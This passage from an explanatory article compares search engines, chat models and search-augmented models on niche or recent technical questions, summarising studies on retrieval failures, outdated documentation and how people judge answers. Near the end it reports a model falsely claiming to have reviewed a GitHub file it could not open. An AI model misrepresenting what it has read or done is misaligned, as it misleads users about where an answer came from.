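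e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + e^5) ≈ 0.38

and the likeliest answer is still the old one. If the notes also push "timeout" down to 2, it becomes

e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + e^2) ≈ 0.92

The release notes raised "deadline" by the same amount both times.

The prompt itself stated the old club, so the test did not isolate the conflict between the page and the model's memory. That may make it more like a software project, where the user's existing code and instruction files often contain the old call. The researchers observed the layers without intervening in them, so they can describe the pattern but not its cause. In a separate test, repeating the full question after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failures, perhaps because the question is otherwise far back in the input.

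### When the pages disagree

A real search usually returns several pages, which may disagree. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, using a set of tools and tests called TREK. They collected 144 hard questions about fast-changing facts from three existing benchmarks. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with OpenAI's web search.

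To find out why a model with search had failed, they ran each wrong answer through these checks:

1. Did the search results include the pages with the answer, or others with the same information? If not, another model judged whether the queries had been adequate. Poor queries counted as a query failure, and good ones as a retrieval failure.
2. Could the model answer when it received only the right pages? If not, the failure was one of interpretation, such as misreading a table.
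3. If it could, did it still answer correctly when the other pages from its search were put back alongside the right ones? If it now failed, the extra pages had distracted it.

The third check makes the method convincing because the model, the question and the right pages stay the same, so a change in the answer must come from the additional pages or from chance. The researchers ran the later checks even when the search had missed something, so one wrong answer could count as more than one kind of failure. Human reviewers agreed closely with the results.

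For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the reviewed failures involved a problem after retrieval, and 27.8% involved the query or the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. The main problem was distraction by conflicting pages, though misinterpretation became more common on harder questions.

Hu and colleagues then built fixed sets of documents to see which pages do the most harm. Each set contained the right pages along with a similar number of misleading ones. These are the results for GPT-5.4 mini:

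| Misleading pages in the input | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same kinds, plus re-dated and invented claims | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages did the least damage, since the model could often judge them by their dates. Recent pages about something slightly different were harder for it to handle. For example, a question about who holds a world record might come with a newer page about the United States record. For question A, the equivalent is last week's thread about E4138, which is newer than the right thread but useless.

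The models relied heavily on the pages' dates and web addresses. When the researchers swapped the dates of outdated and correct pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping web addresses in sets that contained invented claims lowered it by 23.6 points. Having a model assess each page separately before answering raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% when the set contained invented claims and visible addresses, but it didn't help when pages were merely outdated. A user can request the same step by asking the model to list, for each source, the version it covers and what it recommends.

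Search can make a strong model's answers worse when the search tool is poor. GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% from memory, but 41.0% with Tavily, a search service for AI systems, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. The weaker model Qwen3.8-27B improved with every tool, from 16.7% to between 31.9% and 47.2%, because it had less knowledge to begin with.

These findings seem to contradict Kale's, since Kale blamed most failures on queries and sources. Differences between the tests explain much of the disagreement. Kale allowed only two searches, so it was hard to recover from a poor first one, and asked simple questions that a good page nearly settles. Kale's annotators also chose a single cause for each failure. If a search returned both an old page and a current one, an annotator might have blamed the source where Hu and colleagues would have blamed distraction.

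### Why 93.5% and 70.1% can both be right

Luna scored higher than GPT-5.4 (93.5% against 70.1%) despite being a light model, mostly because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Walters and colleagues asked for single facts, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for, and left unanswered questions out of the score. Hu and colleagues chose questions that need several steps or careful searching, and 64 of their 144 came from SealQA, whose writers kept revising each question until leading models consistently failed it.

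| Source of the questions | Number | GPT-5.4 with search |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 49 | 85.7% |
| InfoDeepSeek | 31 | 77.4% |
| SealQA | 64 | 54.7% |
| All | 144 | 70.1% |

GPT-5.4's overall score depends on the mix of questions, since it scored 85.7% on those from FreshQA and 54.7% on those from SealQA. Some answer keys were also out of date by the time of the test, so a few answers marked wrong may have been right.

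The question about Bernardo Silva is closer to looking up a renamed parameter in one set of release notes, while SealQA is closer to working out which of three libraries causes a crash when each has a changelog and many old forum threads.

### Following the documentation

Code adds a difficulty because the model has to use the new information correctly as well as repeat it. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Lag Behind* by giving models the right document every time. They collected 270 changes released after December 2023 in eight Python libraries: 45 deprecated functions with a recommended replacement, 128 changed functions and 97 new ones. They asked eleven models, all trained on data from before the changes, to write a short working example for each change.

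The researchers first checked whether the code made any attempt to use the update, and then whether the code that did so would run.

| What the model received | Attempted the update | Ran, among those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the change | 74.64% | 42.55% |
| The description and the documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% |

The last column covers only code that used the update. Multiplying the two columns gives the approximate share of all examples that used the update and ran, which is 32% with the description (0.746 × 0.426) and 62% with the documentation (0.929 × 0.664). Full documentation nearly doubled the success rate. It helped more than the blanked-out descriptions in LibEvoBench did, as one would expect, because it included the parameters.

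Changed functions were the hardest, and even with documentation only 58% of the attempts at these ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most strongly with the model's memory, and their examples of failure fit this explanation. In the most common failure with changed functions, the model used the right function but left out the change to its parameters, which is what would go wrong in question C. In another example, GPT-4o mini received the documentation for NumPy's new function unique_values but wrote code with the old function unique.

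Not all the failures are evidence of a conflict, though. Among programs that attempted the update and still failed under the best prompt, 47.9% failed for unrelated reasons such as syntax errors. The eleven models tested were weak at programming by current standards. Several have fewer than 10 billion weights, and the best, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024.

Asking the model to reason first and then check its own work raised the share of attempts that ran from about 66% to 74%. The check was to confirm that the code didn't contain the old function, that it used the new one with all required parameters, and that it had no invented arguments. Most of the gain came from this check, which is easy to add to any request for code.

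### Results from newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than any of those in Kale's, Hu's and Ashik's tests, and Luna was never the strongest of its series. Some newer results come from the makers of web frameworks. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* gives results from March 2026 for 21 tasks, with and without a documentation file in the project:

| Model | Without the file | With the file |
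|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% |

With so few tasks, each additional success adds about 5 points, so GPT-5.4 solved two more tasks and Opus 4.6 solved six more. The scores all rose, and by much more than Ashik's results would suggest for models that start from such high scores. When the right documentation is in the project, a strong coding model seems to follow it nearly every time. Next.js now provides coding agents with documentation that matches the installed version.

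The models of late 2026 do even better on a similar set of tasks for Nuxt, another web framework. In Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon completed 100% of the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 97%. These scores may include help from documentation, so they don't show how well the models do from memory. Astra completed 84% of the tasks on the first try and most of the rest when it tried again.

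## What happens when people use search or chat on the same task

The agents that completed every Nuxt task worked from instructions someone else had written. A person with a real problem has to describe it, judge the answer and decide when to stop, and can go wrong at any of these steps even with an excellent tool. Researchers have studied this by giving people the same tasks and different tools. Their experiments are small, and most used GPT-3.5, so the error rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The findings about how people behave are probably less dated.

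### Tasks from two university courses

In *Understanding Help-Seeking Behavior of Students Using LLMs vs. Web Search*, Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2024) watched 39 students write queries in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of a database. Each student solved two problems, with up to 15 minutes and a different source of help for each. The sources were web search, ordinary ChatGPT, and a chatbot the researchers had set up for the course and told not to give away the answer.

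Queries written with either chatbot got higher marks on average than those written with web search, but the result isn't statistically significant. If all three sources were equally good, chance would produce differences at least this large about 14% of the time. The design was also weak for comparing web search with ordinary ChatGPT, the comparison that matters most here, because no student used both. Twenty-one students used web search and the course chatbot, and 18 used the two chatbots.

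SQL is decades old and the web has many examples of it, so these questions were neither rare nor recent. The choice of tool may make little difference for such questions, though 39 students are too few to establish that.

*Comparing the Utility, Preference, and Performance of Course Material Search Functionality* (Pasquarelli, Koutcheme and Hellas, 2024) found clearer differences between tasks. Fourteen students looked things up in the online materials of a web development course. Each did five tasks with a search bar and five with a GPT-3.5 RAG chatbot that drew on the same pages.

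Students looked up single facts faster with the search bar. They took 23 seconds on average to find the grade for a score of 86%, compared with 49 seconds with the chatbot. They summarised long pages faster with the chatbot, which cut the average time from 148 seconds to 87 on one task and from 234 to 118 on another, but the summaries they wrote with it got lower marks. The chatbot often retrieved the wrong pages or none at all and then invented an answer, which the students often accepted.

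The search bar led to a different mistake on a task that asked how to store passwords securely. All seven students with the search bar found that they should hash the passwords, which means storing a scrambled version that is very hard to reverse. Only two mentioned adding a salt, random data that makes identical passwords look different once hashed. Some students had read only the passage the search highlighted and missed the rest of the list, while the chatbot gave the whole list at once.

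These tasks may make the chatbot look slightly better than it is. The researchers chose tasks that both tools could handle, and after a pilot they changed one that the chatbot had answered wrongly even though its input included the right passage.

Kumar and colleagues also cite research by Yen and colleagues in which professionals preferred web search when they didn't know the subject or the problem was poorly defined, because the results were more varied. They preferred a language model when they thought people had discussed the problem often and when they knew enough to spot a wrong answer. This weakens the argument that question B belongs with a chat model, since an unexplained delay is a poorly defined problem. The professionals may have been worried about settling too early on one explanation, which is reasonable if the model offers only one.

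### Ten minutes to find a thesis

Khodakov's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing User Behavior in Information Retrieval Using Traditional Search Engines and LLMs*, used a much newer model. Participants had to find a Delft student who had won a little-known thesis prize for 2019–2020, give the title of the student's thesis, and name the journal in which a supervisor later published a paper based on it. The question isn't technical, but few pages contain the answer. The pandemic had delayed the prize, so two students received theirs in the same year. The winner's LinkedIn profile also misspelled the name of the society that awards the prize, which makes the profile harder to find with an exact search.

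Khodakov randomly assigned 14 people to use DuckDuckGo with its AI features off and 14 to use xAI's Grok 4.3 with web search. They had ten minutes.

| | DuckDuckGo | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with one of the two answers right | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| People with both right | 0 | 0 |
| Average time | 566 seconds | 442 seconds |
| Average number of queries | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Average number of websites visited | 8.5 | 1.6 |
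| Average satisfaction, out of 7 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The task was too hard to show which tool is more accurate. One success among 14 people is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 34%. People with a searching model still did surprisingly badly, given that leading models find about 90% of the answers in BrowseComp. Those results don't include Grok 4.3, and people had only ten minutes here, while BrowseComp's human searchers had two hours. But the Grok users stopped with more than two and a half minutes left on average, so many of them must have accepted a wrong answer or given up.

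Some chat users suspected that the model might be wrong and wrote prompts such as "are you sure", "do not hallucinate" and "give me a more credible source". Yet several of them never opened a website to check. The DuckDuckGo users opened far more pages but did no better. One followed names through university pages to a thesis on quantum networks, but the correct thesis was about mental health chatbots.

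Participants rated their satisfaction before they could learn whether their answers were right, so the higher rating for Grok reflects the experience of searching. However, Khodakov found no significant difference in satisfaction between the tools among people who habitually compare many options before deciding.

The second task was to identify apple diseases from photographs. Three of the 14 Grok users got one of the two answers right, and none of the DuckDuckGo users did. Grok could take the photographs as input, but DuckDuckGo has no reverse image search.

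### Do programmers notice wrong answers?

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found at least one error in 52% of its answers. That figure is now history, but the breakdown is relevant to niche questions:

| Questions | Answers with an error |
|---|---|
| Most viewed 10% | 45% |
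| Least viewed 10% | 58% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 47% |
| Posted after it | 58% |

ChatGPT did worse on rare questions and on recent ones. The effect of recency may be larger than measured, because GPT-3.5's stated cutoff was more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and some of the questions classed as old were probably posted after that cutoff. But ChatGPT also made errors on nearly half of the most popular questions, so rarity and recency explain only part of the problem. It misunderstood the question more often than it got a fact wrong.

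Kabir and colleagues then showed 12 programmers pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from Stack Overflow that the asker had accepted. The programmers could search the web and run the code, but couldn't use Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They still failed to recognise 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers. Seven of the 12 said the clear, thorough explanations had made them believe a wrong answer.

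The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases. That figure is high partly because the researchers had chosen eight questions of which ChatGPT had got five wrong. If correctness had no influence on the choice, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would still have been wrong.

The programmers also had an advantage over people using a search engine, because the researchers gave them the human answer. A searcher has to find it, and it may be out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* that 58.4% of the obsolete answers they examined were probably already obsolete when posted, so a recent date on a page doesn't guarantee current information. Users had updated only 20.5% of such answers after someone pointed out the problem.

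### A non-technical test with a planted error

The clearest measurement of what happens when a model is wrong comes from an experiment on choosing cars. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose cars for a delivery business. From each of five pairs, participants had to pick the car with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a search engine built on Bing's results, and others used GPT-3.5 without web access. The researchers gave everyone the same last pair, which included a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong.

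| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right on the first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right on the last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

People using the chat model took half as long as those using search and were no less accurate, provided the model's figures were right. When the figures were wrong, most people followed them, and nobody who got a wrong answer asked again. Both groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

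Success on the last pair depended on how people asked. Of the 51 people using GPT-3.5, 30 sent a single query, and 23 of those 30 got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. Most of the 23 had pasted in the whole question. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all got accurate figures and chose correctly. Breaking a question into parts may work for technical questions too, such as asking which parameters fetch takes in the installed version before asking for the finished program.

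In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues tested a warning that highlighted a figure in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the hard pair, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting and 53% with red highlighting. When the researchers also marked the more probable figures in green, 58% chose correctly. The warnings worked mainly because they prompted people to ask again.

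The researchers set up the experiment so that the warnings would mostly mark real errors, though. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard pair, so its errors mostly came where its confidence was low. But a model can also be confident in an outdated answer. In the earlier example with 50,000 old files and 500 new ones, a model that followed the frequencies would give "timeout" a probability of about 99%, and this scheme would mark it green.

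Later research on everyday searches is more favourable to chat models. Khodakov cites a study by Kaiser and colleagues in which ChatGPT users were faster and more accurate than Google users. But Khodakov also cites Liang and colleagues, who found that people checked nothing beyond the generated answer in 53% of searches with Bing Chat.

### What makes an answer look good

People's stated preference for search or chat can depend on which they use first. Of the seven students in the web development course who started with the chatbot, six preferred the search bar and one preferred neither. Of the seven who started with the search bar, five preferred the chatbot and two preferred neither. Pasquarelli and colleagues suggest that people remember the later tool better, or that the students had got used to the tasks by the time they used it.

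Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected much more evidence on preferences. Between March and May 2025, visitors to their website asked questions of their own, received answers from two unnamed models that could search, and voted for the better one. The researchers analysed about 12,000 votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score and predicts the winner from the difference:

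P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of the two answers. Each score depends on the model that wrote the answer and on features such as length. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. To find out whether the quality of the citations mattered, the researchers had a language model classify each citation in about 800 conversations as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it.

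Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage in supporting citations on the researchers' standardised scale gives an answer a 57% chance of winning:

1 / (1 + e^−0.29) ≈ 0.57

The same advantage in irrelevant citations also gives 57%. Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect, so voters apparently didn't penalise them. The study was correlational, and voters may have liked something else about the answers with many links. But these results are what one would expect if people rarely open the links.

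The votes favour search when people need facts. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro without search against models that had it. The models with search won 126 contests and lost 90, with 99 ties, and their lead was clearest on factual lookups. In a separate part of the same site, where people expected an ordinary chat model, Gemini did about equally well with and without search. But votes measure what people like, and someone who asks about an unfamiliar error code can't easily tell which of two explanations is true.

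### Asking for the "latest" library

Some people ask models without web search for current information, as if the models had access to it. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in 11,429 public conversations about Python from 2023 and 2024. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without web access. The researchers used language models to screen the conversations, then read the likely cases themselves.

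Only six conversations contained a request that relied on the model being up to date, such as "Migrate ths code to the latest openai api". In three of them, the model's reply included its training cutoff before the answer. The other three replies included no warning, and two of those users then appeared to have trouble with the code. One eventually worked out that the library version was outdated and gave the model a link to the official documentation.

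Six in 11,429 is about one conversation in 1,900, but this does not show that nearly everyone else understood training cutoffs. The researchers counted only explicit requests for something "latest", "current" or similar. Question C contains no such word, so someone who asked it believing the model was up to date would not be counted. The screening may also have missed some cases, and a user who typed "latest" may have known about the cutoff and asked anyway.

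A far more common mistake, found in 221 conversations, was assuming that the model could open web pages. Users pasted links to manuals and asked the model to read them. In about a quarter of these conversations, the model stated that it lacked this or a similar ability. In some others, it wrote as if it had read the page. When one user asked about an audio library, the answer began by claiming to have reviewed a file on GitHub that the model could not open.

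Most chat products can now open links, so asking them to do so is usually reasonable. Users may still assume the model has searched when it has answered from memory. They can quickly check whether the answer has citations and open the most relevant one.

### What a wrong answer costs

Whether that extra time is worthwhile depends on what happens if the answer is wrong. A simple formula for the expected cost of asking is

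cost = asking time + checking time + (1 − p) × [d × r + (1 − d) × L]

Here p is the chance that the answer is right, and d is the chance that the user notices an error. r is the loss from redoing the work after noticing an error, and L is the loss from an error that nobody notices in time. The experiments give a rough idea of d. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study, who were asked to judge the answers and could run the code, noticed 61% of the wrong ones. In the car experiment, nobody who got a wrong answer from GPT-3.5 asked again, so d was close to zero.

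All the numbers in the following examples are invented, and the costs are in minutes. Suppose first that the question is about code the user can run. Running it takes 2 minutes and reveals 95% of errors, redoing the work takes 10 minutes, and an unnoticed error costs 240. The part in square brackets is then

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 240 = 21.5

Getting an answer from a chat model without search takes 1 minute, and the answer is right 70% of the time. Finding and reading an answer with a search engine takes 10 minutes, and getting one from a search-augmented model takes 3. Answers from both are right 90% of the time.

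| Tool | Expected cost for code that can be run |
|---|---|
| Closed-book model | 1 + 2 + 0.3 × 21.5 ≈ 9.5 |
| Search engine | 10 + 2 + 0.1 × 21.5 ≈ 14.2 |
| Search-augmented model | 3 + 2 + 0.1 × 21.5 ≈ 7.2 |

The closed-book model beats the search engine even though it is wrong three times as often, because running the code catches nearly all of the model's mistakes with little effort.

Now suppose the question is about a database setting that determines whether data survives a power cut. The user can't cut the power to a live server to test it, and an unnoticed error leads to 1,000 minutes of recovery work. Without checking, the user has a 10% chance of noticing an error. Spending 5 minutes on the manual page for the right version raises that chance to 50%.

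| Method | Expected cost for a setting that can't be tested |
|---|---|
| Closed-book model, no checking | 1 + 0.3 × 901 ≈ 271 |
| Search-augmented model, links unopened | 3 + 0.1 × 901 ≈ 93 |
| Search engine, manual checked | 10 + 5 + 0.1 × 505 ≈ 66 |
| Search-augmented model, manual checked | 3 + 5 + 0.1 × 505 ≈ 59 |

The closed-book answer was second best and is now by far the worst. Reading the manual now saves more time than choosing the better of the last two tools. With a search-augmented model and these numbers, the 5 minutes of reading save time on average whenever an unnoticed error would waste more than 135 minutes.

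The formula leaves out some losses, such as the time people waste doubting a right answer. It also treats every wrong answer alike, even though a reply of "I don't know" wastes only the time the user took to ask.

### An experiment on niche questions

None of the experiments described here tested people on rare or recent technical questions with one of the leading models of late 2026. Kabir and colleagues asked this kind of question, but they used a model from 2023 and didn't test a search engine. Khodakov used a 2026 model and asked about a rare fact, but the question wasn't technical and almost everyone failed it.

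A better experiment would recruit working programmers and give them five kinds of task:

- an error message that a single public page explains
- a fault that they know only by its symptoms
- a function that changed after the model's training cutoff
- a setting whose effect they can't test during the session
- a question with no answer anywhere, for which the right response is to report that

Each programmer would use a search engine without generated summaries, a chat model with search off, and the same model with search on. Using the same model would separate the benefit of searching from the benefit of a better model. Programmers would use each tool on different tasks, and in random order because order clearly affects which tool people prefer. A pilot would screen out tasks that nearly everyone or almost no one solves.

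Before learning the result, participants would state how sure they were of each answer and whether they would act on it. Their responses, the times and the correct answers would supply every number in the cost formula except r and L, which depend on the user's situation.

The experiment would need about 150 answers per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 75%. (With 14 per tool, as in Khodakov's experiment, the difference would have to be roughly 50 percentage points.) Comparing three tools on five kinds of task would take 150 × 3 × 5 = 2,250 answers, or 250 programmers doing nine tasks each. The real number would be somewhat higher, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. The researchers would also need new questions about recent changes each time they repeated the experiment, since the old ones might be in the next model's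 training data.
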